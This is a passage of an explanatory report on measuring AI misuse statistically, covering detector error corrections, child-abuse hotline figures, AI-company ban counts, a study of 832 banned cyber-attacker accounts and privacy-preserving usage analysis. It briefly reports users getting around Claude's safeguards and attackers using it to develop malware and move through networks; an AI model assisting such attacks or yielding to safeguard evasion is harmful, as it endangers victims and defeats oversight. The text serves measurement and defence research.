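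Medical researchers call this problem verification bias, which arises when people who test positive are more likely than others to get the definitive examination. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA level is above a threshold, so they learn little about cancer in men below it. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, checking only the positives makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low. The Delft check has a milder form of the same bias, because a flagged conversation was 18 times as likely to be included as an unflagged one. Both distortions appear in the table. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals.

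### Two-phase sampling

Begg and Greenes proposed the usual correction, which is the weighting used in the table. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains that it takes the proportion of cases among the checked people and applies it to the unchecked people with the same test results. The simulation study with the PSA example found such corrections inadequate when there are few false negatives, and the Delft check has at most two.

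Checking more unflagged items would narrow the range. If the researchers had checked 2,000 unflagged conversations and found 20 cases, the estimate would still be 4.0%, but the range would shrink to between 3.6% and 4.4%. Nearly all of these conversations would be harmless, so reading them would be much less upsetting than reading the flagged ones.

Two-phase sampling builds this check in from the start. In the first phase, a cheap detector sorts everything into groups. In the second, people check a random sample from each group, and each case they find counts for as many items as it represents:

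estimated cases in a group = items in the group × cases found / items checked

In this illustration, a detector like Qwen3.5 groups the 50,041 conversations by how many of the two questions it answered yes to. The numbers are invented, except for the total and the size of the first group.

| Detector's answers | Conversations | Checked | Cases found | Estimated cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 2,643 | 500 | 290 | 1,533 |
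| Yes to one | 3,000 | 500 | 50 | 300 |
| No to both | 44,398 | 1,000 | 2 | 89 |
| Total | 50,041 | 2,000 | 342 | 1,922 |

The estimated prevalence is 1,922 out of 50,041, or 3.8%, with a margin of error of about 0.4 points. The unweighted share, 342 out of 2,000 or 17%, overstates prevalence because reviewers deliberately looked where cases were likely. The middle group is sampled separately because the cases that a detector narrowly misses tend to be there. This design needs 2,000 checks, fewer than the 2,643 that the Delft reviewer made, and it exposes reviewers to 342 abusive conversations instead of more than 1,500.

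Two-phase sampling doesn't need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity, so it avoids the risk of using estimates taken from a different kind of material. However, it needs reviewers who can recognise a case. In the Delft check, agreement between the three researchers was about 0.73, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Reviewing a larger sample can't resolve disagreements that come from an unclear definition of a case.

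The method also works poorly when misuse is very rare. In the earlier illustration, the detector missed 5 cases in a million conversations. If staff checked 10,000 unflagged conversations, they would almost certainly find nothing. When a check finds no cases, a standard rule sets the upper limit at 3 divided by the number checked. Here that is 300 per million, or three times the true prevalence. Staff would do better to loosen the detector first, so that nearly all the cases fall into groups small enough to check properly.

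### What researchers learned from AI-written web pages

The most developed corrections in 2026 come from research on how much of the web's text is AI-written. Such text isn't misuse in itself, but its detectors, like those for misuse, miss real cases and raise false alarms. Hardly anyone published text from a capable language model before 2022, so nearly every flag on an older page is a false alarm. Old pages therefore give researchers an almost unlimited supply of known non-cases, which studies of misuse usually lack.

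Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) applied the detector Open Pangram to 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Pew warned that these probably included false positives, but it published the flagged shares without correcting for them.

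*LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Elazar and Antoniak, 2026) corrects for its detector's mistakes. It studies arXiv, a website where scientists post papers, which had just restricted review papers in computer science because so many seemed to be AI-written. One of its two methods estimates the AI-written share of a group of papers from the adjectives in them. For papers from 2020 to 2022, this method put the share at 13.1% for reviews and 1.9% for other papers. Without a correction, the estimate would have been about 11 percentage points higher for reviews than for other papers even if nobody had used AI. A detector of sexualised images that raised more false alarms on photographs of women would distort a comparison between women and men in the same way.

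Elazar and Antoniak therefore applied the Rogan-Gladen formula to each group with its own false-alarm rate. The corrected AI-written shares for 2025 were 28.2% for reviews and 18.9% for other papers. Their second method, a commercial version of Pangram, had flagged none of the older papers, so they left its estimates of 43.3% and 23.3% uncorrected. Both methods gave a higher share for reviews, but their estimates for reviews differ by 15 points even after accounting for false alarms.

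In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate prevalence and the detectors' error rates together in one statistical model, so uncertainty about the error rates widens the range around the prevalence estimate. They analysed 5.1 million pages from 2019 to August 2026, mainly with the detector Open Pangram. They set it to flag 1% of human-written text in standard test collections, but on real pages from before 2022 it flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The false alarms clustered on particular websites, which suggests that page templates triggered the detector.

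Some of those flags could have been early AI text. To check, Visokay and colleagues ran a stronger commercial detector, Pangram 4, on 20,100 of the old pages, including 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged. Pangram 4 flagged two pages, neither among the 1,593.

Sensitivity was harder to measure because nobody has a large set of web pages known to be AI-written. The researchers instead used the test collections, leaving out those that overlapped with the detector's training data. Leaving these out lowered the detector's measured sensitivity on fully AI-written English text from 90% to about 73%. Using the higher figure would have made the estimated prevalence about 20% too low. Results from their second detector, Binoculars, show how unreliable test collections can be. It caught 34% to 73% of the AI text in them, but in recent web data it flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram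 flagged.

The final estimate is that 23.6% of web pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026, with a range of 22.9% to 24.4%. The range is narrow because the model assumes that the detectors' error rates changed only once, after 2021. From then on, no pages are known to be free of AI text, so a rise in flagged pages could mean more AI text or more false alarms. Assuming that the error rates never changed gives an estimate of 27.7%, but fits the data much worse. When the researchers let specificity drift freely in a pilot version, the estimate fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed. They describe the 23.6% as conditional on their assumption about error rates, and the figure is best quoted with that condition.

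### When the correction gives a negative number

The Rogan-Gladen formula gives a negative prevalence whenever the share of conversations flagged is smaller than the assumed false-alarm rate. In the million-conversation illustration, the detector raises about 995 flags if its true specificity is 99.91%. A provider that assumes a specificity of 99.9% expects 1,000 false alarms, so it estimates a prevalence of minus 5 cases per million.

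In Pew Research Center's data, the detector flagged 0.76% of pages on US government (.gov) sites in the first half of 2026. With the overall false-alarm rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 70% (assumed here for illustration), the corrected share is minus 0.3%. But government sites had a lower false-alarm rate, about 0.3% before ChatGPT, and using that figure gives a corrected share of plus 0.6%. The 0.3% false-alarm rate and the 0.76% flagged share are each based on about five flagged pages, so the data can't show whether AI text on government sites had increased.

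Many researchers replace a negative corrected estimate with zero. *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity* includes this step in its formula for antibody surveys. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does the same for an AI judge that decides whether two comments on a scientific paper make the same point. The judge had wrongly matched 3 of 94 known non-matches (3.2%), so any group in which it matched less than 3.2% of pairs got a corrected share of zero.

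Readers may mistake a published zero for proof that there are no cases. Replacing negative estimates with zero also makes averages too high. If 100 online forums have no misuse, chance will make some of their estimates slightly positive and others slightly negative, and only the positive errors will remain in the average. It is safer to keep negative values in the calculations and publish the part of the range above zero. For the 995 flags, that would be 0 to about 60 cases per million if the specificity is known exactly, and the upper limit would be higher if it isn't.

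If the whole range is below zero, chance is an unlikely explanation and the error rates are probably wrong. For example, applying the unweighted figures from the Delft check (98% sensitivity and 70% specificity) to the 5.3% of conversations that Qwen3.5 flagged gives a prevalence of minus 36%. Edwards and colleagues advise discarding combinations of error rates that could not have produced the observed flagged share. The researcher then has to remeasure the error rates on material like that in the study, or switch to two-phase sampling.

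If the detector flags nothing, the formula gives an estimate of zero or less, whatever error rates are used. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that checked the work of AI agents handling transactions and flagged no defects in a batch where human reviewers found 23.

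## Reading hotline reports and account bans

Correcting a detector's mistakes requires a sample that someone can recheck. Hotlines and companies usually publish only totals, so the reader has to work out what each total contains. The main worry is reporting bias, where some cases are more likely to be counted than others.

A sensible procedure is to split the count by who reported, the reason they gave, and what the reporting form allowed them to say, and then to check whether the law, staffing, detection software or number of duplicates changed during the period. Any one of these changes can produce a trend by itself.

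### Taking a hotline total apart

The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) received 21.3 million reports through its CyberTipline in 2025. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, members of the public sent about 170,000 of them, including about 5,700 from victims. Companies sent the other 99%. Only about 300 companies sent reports, and five of them accounted for more than three quarters of all reports. If one of those five installs a new scanner, the national total can jump.

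In 2024, the REPORT Act obliged companies to report child sex trafficking and online enticement, as they already had to do for CSAM. According to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), platforms filed 8,480 trafficking reports in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC says the reports are beginning to give a more realistic picture of how many children are affected, but doesn't claim that trafficking itself grew twelvefold. Its explanation means that ascertainment rose.

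NCMEC's analysts label the files that companies send, 14.6 million of them in 2025, and mark those that look AI-made. The number they mark depends partly on how many analysts there are and what they have learned to recognise.

Duplicates make up much of any file count. Companies sent 29.4 million images in 2025, of which 13.9 million were unique, and 26.3 million videos, of which 7.3 million were unique. Images of one child have turned up more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. The full count therefore reflects how much material is circulating, while the unique count is closer to how much exists, and neither shows how many children are depicted.

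### One checkbox with several meanings

NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* lists 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Most of this 300-fold rise is unrelated to anyone misusing a model.

The companies' reporting form has a box labelled "Generative AI". The Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that a tick is supposed to mean the file has "content that is believed to be Generative Artificial Intelligence". In practice, companies also ticked the box when a user typed a request for abusive images, when a user uploaded a known abuse photograph with a prompt, or when they found a known abuse photograph in training data for a model. They could give the reason in a free-text field, but a company that files thousands of automated reports may leave it blank.

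In July 2025 the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 reports of AI-related CSAM in six months, including 380,000 from Amazon and 75,000 from OpenAI. The headline was about AI-generated images flooding the internet. In September, NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call* (2025) reported a rise from 6,835 reports in the first half of 2024 to 440,419 in the first half of 2025, with no breakdown. It is unclear why the two totals for the same six months differ by about 45,000. A press release for a Senate bill about keeping CSAM out of AI models cited the Times as evidence that AI-generated material had proliferated.

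Two Bloomberg reporters found the mistake in January 2026. The Star's reprint of their story, *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*, includes a statement from Amazon that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. The company had compared data gathered to train its models with a database of known abuse images and reported the matches. By Pfefferkorn's calculation, at least 78% of the half-year's "Generative AI" reports therefore involved no AI-made CSAM.

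Pfefferkorn wrote to NCMEC on the day the story appeared. She argued that its staff had known about the ambiguity for at least a year and should replace the single box with more specific options. NCMEC replied that it was already modernising its system, but that companies decide what to disclose. Amazon's reports had included neither the file nor its hash, a digital fingerprint that software uses to recognise copies. Fallon McNulty, who directs the CyberTipline, had told Bloomberg that nothing could be done with such reports.

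Amazon said it deliberately set a loose threshold for matches to avoid missing anything. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* reports the company's claim that when it set up this reporting channel in 2024, it warned NCMEC that the reports would lack the details needed to act on them.

A better form would have helped only if Amazon had filled it in. Amazon could also have cleared up the confusion with a short public statement. But NCMEC controlled the published total, and in September 2025 it could have listed Amazon's reports separately, as it did the following March, even without knowing what was in them.

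The January correction soon had to be revised too. Amazon has since reviewed all 1,098,047 of the year's training-data reports, confirmed 4,376 as CSAM and retracted the rest. The scanner's positive predictive value was therefore 0.4%. At that rate, about 1,500 of the 380,000 reports that at first seemed to be photographs of real victims would be genuine.

The figures also don't quite support Pfefferkorn's conclusion that there never was a massive increase in AI-generated CSAM and that reports of it were "very low-volume". Without Amazon, the newspaper's half-year total still came to about 105,000 reports, compared with 6,835 from all sources a year earlier. Many of the 105,000 may not have involved AI-made images, but Amazon's scanner doesn't explain that increase.

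### Four totals for one year

NCMEC published this breakdown of the 2025 reports in March 2026. Apart from the first row, each number is a minimum.

| What the report concerned | Reports |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data | 1.1 million |
| CSAM that other companies found in training data | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made CSAM | 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate it from an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000 |
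| Users engaging with or altering a CSAM file with AI, no text prompt included | 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as chat-based exploitation | 3,000 |
| Some link to AI, but unclear what | 133,000 |

The total for 2025 is 1.5 million reports if any link to AI counts, about 400,000 without Amazon's scans, and 7,000 if only reports of a user generating or possessing AI-made CSAM count. Someone planning NCMEC's computer systems needs the largest figure. The smallest is closest to what newspaper readers probably imagined in July 2025, although some of the 133,000 unclear reports may belong in that count.

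NCMEC's annual report adds the 7,000, the 30,000 and the 145,000 to get a fourth figure, 182,000, for reports of offenders possessing, generating or attempting to generate AI-made CSAM. The 145,000 comes from the row about engaging with or altering a file, and without it the total is 37,000. "Engaging" is vague. If someone uploads an old abuse photograph to a chatbot and the company leaves the prompt out of its report, the report could plausibly be counted in that row even though the chatbot produced nothing.

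The rows below Amazon's add up to 330,000, about 70,000 short of the expected 400,000. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) says that NCMEC could not determine AI's role in more than 200,000 reports. The 133,000 unclear reports and the 70,000 missing ones add up to about 200,000, so the missing reports are probably unclear too.

One can also count files instead of reports. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC's staff categorised more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-made, while companies annotated just over 11,000. If the staff were always right and their list included all of the companies' files, the companies had recognised about 7% of the AI-made files they sent. (A later section explains how the overlap between two such lists can also help to estimate what both missed.) Companies were therefore both marking reports that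 contained nothing AI-made and leaving most of the AI-made files unmarked.

### Where 8,411% comes from

The front page of Childlight's *2026 Into the Light Index on Global Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse* (2026), by a research institute at the University of Edinburgh, gives an 8,411% rise in "reports of AI-generated CSAM globally". EconoTimes traces it to NCMEC's figures for 2023 and 2025, and the calculation is easy to reproduce:

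(400,000 − 4,700) / 4,700 = 84.11, or 8,411%

Childlight was right to leave out Amazon's scans, since including them would have given about 31,800%. But its four-digit figure is too precise, because both inputs are rounded and the larger one is given only as "more than 400,000". The figure is also mislabelled, because it is based on reports with some link to AI, and only 7,000 reports in the 2025 breakdown clearly describe users generating or possessing AI-made CSAM.

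Nobody has published a 2023 figure comparable to that 7,000. The increase was 49% if all 4,700 reports from 2023 were of this kind, and fourteenfold if only 500 were. The word "globally" is easier to defend, since 77% of all CyberTipline reports in 2025 involved users outside the United States, but those reports reached NCMEC mostly through companies that report to an American hotline.

The starting year's figure of 4,700 is probably too low, because companies could not flag individual files as AI-made until NCMEC updated the form in October 2023. As an illustration, if a better form had led them to file three times as many reports that year, the rise would be about 2,700%.

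Starting from 2024 gives a smaller increase over a shorter period. Pfefferkorn reports that Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports in 2024. If all of them carried the AI mark, AI-marked reports from other sources rose elevenfold in one year, from about 36,000 in 2024 to about 400,000 in 2025. We can't tell from these figures how much of that rise is real.

According to EconoTimes, Childlight cautions that reporting practices can make the figures look like a surge in AI-generated CSAM. That caution doesn't appear beside the number on the front page. IBTimes UK's *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Explode by More Than 8,400%* (2026) kept the words "AI-linked" and named a US hotline as the source, so its wording is more accurate than Childlight's.

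### A hotline that also searches

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, takes reports of child sexual abuse material from the public, and its analysts also search for it. They assess each image against British law, so the count doesn't depend on how a company fills in a reporting form. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* records 491 reports with realistic AI-made imagery in 2025, up from 193 in 2024. The 2025 reports contained 8,029 criminal images and videos.

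Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports that the IWF found 6,310 AI-made images in the first half of 2026, against 4,512 in all of 2025. The 40% in the headline compares six months with twelve, and the monthly rate was about 2.8 times as high as in 2025.

But these figures cover only still images, and 2025 was a low year for those. The IWF counted 15,036 AI-made images and videos over 2024 and 2025. Of these, 8,029 were from 2025, which leaves about 7,000 for 2024, only 13 of them videos. So still images fell by about a third in 2025, while videos rose from 13 to 3,443. The IWF suggests that people may have switched to making videos as open-source video models became available. The monthly rate for still images in early 2026 was about 1.8 times the 2024 rate, but a full comparison would also need the number of videos.

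The IWF says its totals depend partly on where its analysts look, so active searching introduces its own bias. By the same subtraction, the average report with AI-made imagery contained about 36 files in 2024 and 16 in 2025, so finding a few large collections can shift a year's total.

The IWF also has a passive source in Report Remove, a service for children who want to stop sexual images of themselves from appearing online. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* counts 420 reports in the first half of 2026 from children who believed their images were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of these images may be ordinary photo edits, but the monthly rate doubled, and this source doesn't depend on where analysts choose to search. Both IWF sources increased despite having different weaknesses, which makes a real rise more likely, although news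 coverage could have affected both.

### Eleven million bans

AI companies' enforcement figures should be read the same way. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported banning 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Sent to NCMEC | Stated detection method |
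|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jul–Dec 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 421 pieces of content | Hash matching |
| Jan–Jun 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 613 pieces of content | Hash matching |
| Jul–Dec 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 5,005 pieces of content | Hash matching and classifiers |
| Jan–Jun 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 15,079 reports | Hash matching and classifiers |

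Anthropic doesn't split the bans by reason, and its description of them has changed. In August 2025, it attributed them to violations of its Usage Policy, which sets out what people may not do with Claude (Anthropic, 2025). In January 2026, it also listed violations of its terms of service and its policy on supported regions (Anthropic, 2026). A ban for signing up from an unsupported country can therefore count the same as a ban for writing ransomware. Anthropic may have been banning people in unsupported countries all along and only updated the wording, but the published figures don't show whether it did.

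The ban counts also lack a denominator, the total number of accounts. If that total grew tenfold too, the share that Anthropic banned barely changed. One persistent spammer can open thousands of accounts, so even a correct count of banned accounts is a poor measure of how many people were behind them.

Appeals give some evidence of how many bans were mistakes. Anthropic overturned 3% to 4% of appealed bans in the first three periods and nearly 11% in the fourth. Either more of the new bans were mistakes or the reviewers became more lenient. The 42,000 overturned bans are only 0.4% of the total, but most banned users never appealed. If 11% of all the bans were mistakes, that would be about 1.2 million. That estimate is probably too high, since innocent users have more reason to appeal than the operators of spam accounts.

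The child-safety figures changed both unit and method. The first three count pieces of content and the last counts reports, which may contain several pieces each. The early figures also come from hash matching alone, which finds only copies of known images, whereas classifiers can recognise new ones. In the first half of 2026, hash matching produced 12,614 reports, the classifier for new material 2,018, and other child exploitation 193. (These add up to 254 fewer than the published total.)

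If each hash-matching report contained at least one piece of content, hash matching alone found about 30 times as much content as in late 2024, so the new classifier can't account for most of the rise. Other possible explanations are growth in users, wider scanning and longer lists of known images. Because 84% of the reports concern known images that users uploaded, they provide very little information about how often people use AI to make new ones.

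### A case series of 832 attackers

A case series describes a group of patients that doctors have treated. It can show that a disease exists and what it looks like, but not how common it is, because the patients who reach one clinic may be unlike everyone else who has the disease.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Guru and colleagues compared each account's activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. They found that 560 accounts (67%) had used Claude to develop malware, and 54 (6.5%) had used it for lateral movement, which means moving from one computer to another inside a network they had broken into. Using a risk score, they rated 33% of the accounts as medium risk or higher in the first six months, and 56% in the second six. Anthropic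 summarises the study in *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026).

The study includes these 832 accounts because investigators had enough detail about them to map the techniques. Investigators presumably look more closely at alarming accounts, and if the size of that difference changed during the year, selection alone could produce the published rise. Suppose that 20% of all malicious accounts were medium risk or higher throughout the year. If such accounts were twice as likely as the rest to enter the study in the first half, they would make up 33% of that half's sample. If they were five times as likely in the second half, they would make up 56%.

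The summary gives the 33% and 56% without mentioning detection. The primary report concedes that better detection may have contributed, which is a good reason to find it. (There is also a third version, in Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, based on eleven months of data instead of twelve.)

Guru and colleagues argue that behaviour changed as well. Phishing became less common, and searching for accounts inside compromised networks became more common. Investigators would also see that shift if they had got better at spotting intruders. Better evidence may be that the median account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year, because that number should have risen if investigators had simply begun to record more about each account. The steady median doesn't rule out a change in which accounts they selected.

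The study also claims, in its first key finding, that the number of attackers using AI is growing. The 832 accounts can't show this, because their number depends on how many investigations produced enough detail. They do show that people have used Claude for every stage of an attack in the ATT&CK catalogue, which a case series is enough to establish.

### When looking harder makes a company look worse

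Suppose one company has 1,000 cases on its service and reports 800 of them, while a competitor has 10,000 and reports 200. In a ranking by number of reports, the first company looks four times worse although it has a tenth as many cases, and it could improve its rank by turning off its scanner.

Pfefferkorn makes a similar complaint on Amazon's behalf. Amazon's reports in the July 2025 figures came from checking its training data, and the company says it knows of no case in which its models produced CSAM. Anyone who read the figures as counts of AI-made images would conclude that Amazon's products generated five times as much CSAM as OpenAI's. But Amazon reported its matches before establishing that more than 99% of them were wrong, which left NCMEC with over a million reports it could not use.

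Companies could make their reports easier to compare by publishing how many items they searched. Amazon says that it scanned "billions" of items. If that means at least two billion, its 4,376 confirmed cases are at most about two per million items. Another company could compare its own rate with Amazon's if both used the same list of known images and a similar threshold. Anthropic told Bloomberg that it also searches its training data and has not reported any CSAM from it. Without the number of items scanned, an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic's data contained less CSAM or its search was narrower.

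Amazon says it has substantially reduced its scanner's false positives in 2026, and NCMEC confirms that Amazon's reports have improved. If Amazon now files thousands of training-data reports a year instead of a million, the CyberTipline's total number of AI-related reports could fall by more than half even while misuse grows.

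## Counting misuse in usage logs without exposing users

Unlike a hotline, a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can draw a random sample of all its conversations, apply a case definition to each one, and publish the share that meet it. It knows the denominator exactly. The sample also picks up misuse that hotline reports and ban counts miss because nobody noticed it.

But that denominator covers only one company's users. If Claude refuses a request and the user then gets help from a competitor's model or an open-weight one, Claude's log shows only a failed attempt.

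Companies also leave out parts of their own traffic. Anthropic's 2024 study of Claude conversations and its 2026 pilot with outside researchers both excluded business customers, including everyone who connects their own software to the model through its programming interface (API). This is a serious gap, because a fraud operation that sends thousands of automated messages might well use the API. OpenAI Signals, a set of published statistics on ChatGPT use (OpenAI, 2026), covers only consumer accounts and omits users who give their age as under 18 or have opted out of having their data used for training. If people who plan to misuse ChatGPT opt out more often than others, any misuse rate calculated without them will be too low.

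The conversations are also private. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and affairs, and most of them have done nothing wrong.

### How Clio sorts conversations

Anthropic addresses this problem with Clio, a tool now renamed Anthropic Insights, which works in five steps (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024).

1. A language model reads each conversation and writes a short description of it, such as what the user asked for, without names or other private details.
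2. An algorithm groups similar descriptions into clusters, often thousands of them.
3. Clio drops every cluster that has too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model reads a sample of the descriptions in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short summary.
5. A model checks the summaries and removes any cluster whose summary still contains private information.

Analysts see only the titles, summaries and sizes. In a test on 19,476 synthetic chats with known topics, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

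When Anthropic's safety staff use Clio, they skip the minimum cluster size and the final check, and a few authorised people can trace the results back to accounts. In one run they found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Together, the conversations showed a coordinated spam operation, and Anthropic removed the accounts. A detector that judges one conversation at a time would have missed the operation, because no single conversation broke the rules. Clustering is therefore good at finding kinds of misuse that nobody has defined yet, but Tamkin and colleagues say it is not useful for rare behaviour.

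### What outside researchers received in 2026

In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies with the tool. A Stanford lab studied how people divide work with Claude, an Oxford lab studied how people feel while using it, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how much time it saves programmers. Anthropic believes these are the first public, independent studies of an AI company's usage data.

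Stanford and Oxford each received results from about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations, and METR received results from about 250,000 conversations in Claude Code, a programming tool. All the conversations were from April and May. The researchers saw cluster descriptions and counts, but not the conversations themselves. The samples again left out business customers, and the Claude Code sample included only consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

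Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes how the researchers and Anthropic divided the work. The researchers wrote the questions for Claude to answer about each conversation, with technical help from Anthropic's Societal Impacts team. They tested the questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, before Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the final version. After each run, Anthropic staff read every open-ended cluster and altered or removed 1.8% to 3.3% of them, which covered 3.0% to 4.3% of the conversations. Anthropic also checked the write-ups for accuracy, but the conclusions are the researchers' own.

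Anthropic shared most of the clusters that described misuse but held back those that described how users had got around its safeguards. This is a sensible precaution, but it makes misuse harder to measure. Many kinds of misuse are much rarer than 4% of conversations, so the altered clusters could contain a large share of all cases. They probably also include some of the most serious cases, in which a user got past the safeguards. The published percentages don't separate the clusters about getting around safeguards from those that Anthropic changed for privacy or quality reasons.

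The appendix strongly advises against using clusters to measure how common a harm is. The instructions for naming clusters tell the model to prefer names that clearly describe harmful behaviour, so ordinary legal guidance may end up under "uncredentialed legal advice". If a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one even where none exists. Two runs on the same data also produce different clusters.

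### Why rare misuse disappears

Suppose that the smallest cluster Clio keeps has 50 conversations (an illustrative figure). In a sample of 250,000, that is

50 / 250,000 = 1 in 5,000

Any kind of misuse rarer than 1 in 5,000 will usually be missing from the results. At 1 in 10,000, the sample would contain about 25 cases, and the analyst would see none of them. Even at exactly 1 in 5,000, almost half of all samples would by chance contain fewer than the required 50 cases. The rate has to reach about 1 in 4,000 for 95% of samples to contain enough cases.

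This calculation assumes that all the cases end up in one cluster. If the algorithm splits 80 similar conversations into two groups of 40, both are too small. Anthropic merges some undersized clusters, so these conversations might still appear under a vaguer label, but nobody could count them.

*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) shows how much detail a minimum cluster size can remove. Mehta planted identifiable strings in 3,000 synthetic conversations and sorted the conversations into 54 clusters by topic. Requiring at least 25 conversations per cluster removed 22 clusters, or 41% of the topics. Those clusters had held about 7% of the planted strings, and so probably about 7% of the conversations. Rare misuse would be among the small topics removed.

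At the 2024 price, a larger run of ten million conversations would cost about $4,900 and lower the limit to 1 in 200,000, as long as the number of clusters grew too. However, Anthropic decided to substantially raise its minimum cluster sizes after privacy testers at Imperial College London linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, though not to any person. With a minimum of 500, the limit for a sample of 250,000 would be 1 in 500.

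### Naming the category first

Anthropic's appendix recommends measuring prevalence with fixed categories, and using clusters only to describe what is in each category. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of how often Claude might distort people's beliefs, values or actions. They analyzed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They were not studying misuse, and screened out users with malicious intent.

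An inexpensive model first discarded conversations with almost no relevance, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest against written definitions. The rarest outcome with a published rate was a user acting on Claude's guidance, for instance by sending a message it drafted, and showing signs of regret. This happened in 0.018% of conversations (95% range 0.016% to 0.021%), or about 270 out of 1.5 million. A sample of 250,000 would contain about 45 such conversations, too few to meet a minimum cluster size of 50.

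A fixed category puts all the cases into one count, whether they come up in conversations about romance, homework or money. Researchers can also reuse the definition next month and measure the classifier's mistakes by checking a sample. But somebody has to think of the category in advance, and nobody had thought of the search-engine spam operation. A company can use open clustering to find new kinds of misuse, write a case definition for each, and count the cases with a classifier.

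Small counts can reveal things about individuals even when they are left out of a table. In an example from the appendix, a table covers 100 conversations, 70% with low frustration and 29% with medium. The table omits the high-frustration category because it is too small, but a reader can work out by subtracting that one user was highly frustrated.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one person from a published result, usually by adding random noise. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, give the standard definition. Take any two datasets that are identical except that one contains an extra record. For every set of possible results E, a private method must satisfy

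Pr[result in E, with the record] ≤ e^ε × Pr[result in E, without it] + δ

and the same must hold with the two datasets swapped. The symbol ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and smaller values are more private. At ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.72, so one record can make any result at most 2.72 times as likely, or as unlikely. The δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where this limit fails, and it is zero in the two designs below.

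If each record is one conversation, a person with 100 conversations gets much weaker protection than someone with only one. In the following illustration, each record is a user. A provider has a million users, of whom 100 (1 in 10,000) committed a certain kind of misuse this month.

The first design is randomised response, in which software scrambles each user's yes or no before anyone collects it. At ε = 1, it keeps the true answer with probability e / (1 + e), or 73.1%, and reverses it the rest of the time. A recorded "yes" is therefore very weak evidence against anyone. This is the same as using a detector with 73.1% sensitivity and 73.1% specificity, so the Rogan-Gladen formula recovers the rate:

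estimated rate = (share of yes answers − 0.269) / 0.462

The standard error is

√(0.269 × 0.731 / 1,000,000) / 0.462 = 0.00096

or about 0.1 percentage points. The true rate is 0.01%, a tenth of that. If nobody misused the model, about 268,900 users would still come out as "yes", give or take 440 by chance. The 100 real cases raise the expected total by only 46. To bring the standard error down to half of the true rate, the provider would need about 370 million users.

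In the second design, the provider counts each misuser once and adds a single random number to the total. This number usually comes from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, which has a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 1.4 people when ε = 1.

| | Randomised response | Noise on one central count |
|---|---|---|
| Who handles the true answers | The user's own device | Whoever does the counting |
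| Standard deviation of the noise | About 960 users | About 1.4 users |
| Where an estimate of 100 true cases falls 95% of the time | −1,800 to 2,000 | 97 to 103 |

Both designs offer the same ε, but the second requires people to trust whoever does the counting. For an ordinary chatbot, this takes little extra trust because the company already has the conversations. The requirement matters more when a model runs on the user's phone and the company has never seen the text.

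*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system Google designed to analyze usage data without exposing individual users. Phones encrypt their data and upload it to a sealed area of a server's processor, which Google's staff can't look into. There a small language model assigns each upload to a category, and the software adds noise before any total leaves the sealed area. Outsiders can check in a public log which programs may decrypt the data. Google has used the system to find out what people record with its Recorder app. The system's privacy still depends on the processor's manufacturer, and Cheu and colleagues concede that clues such as processing times could leak information. The system also can't measure misuse of open-weight models that people run privately, since nothing makes those people upload their data.

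### When the noise gets larger

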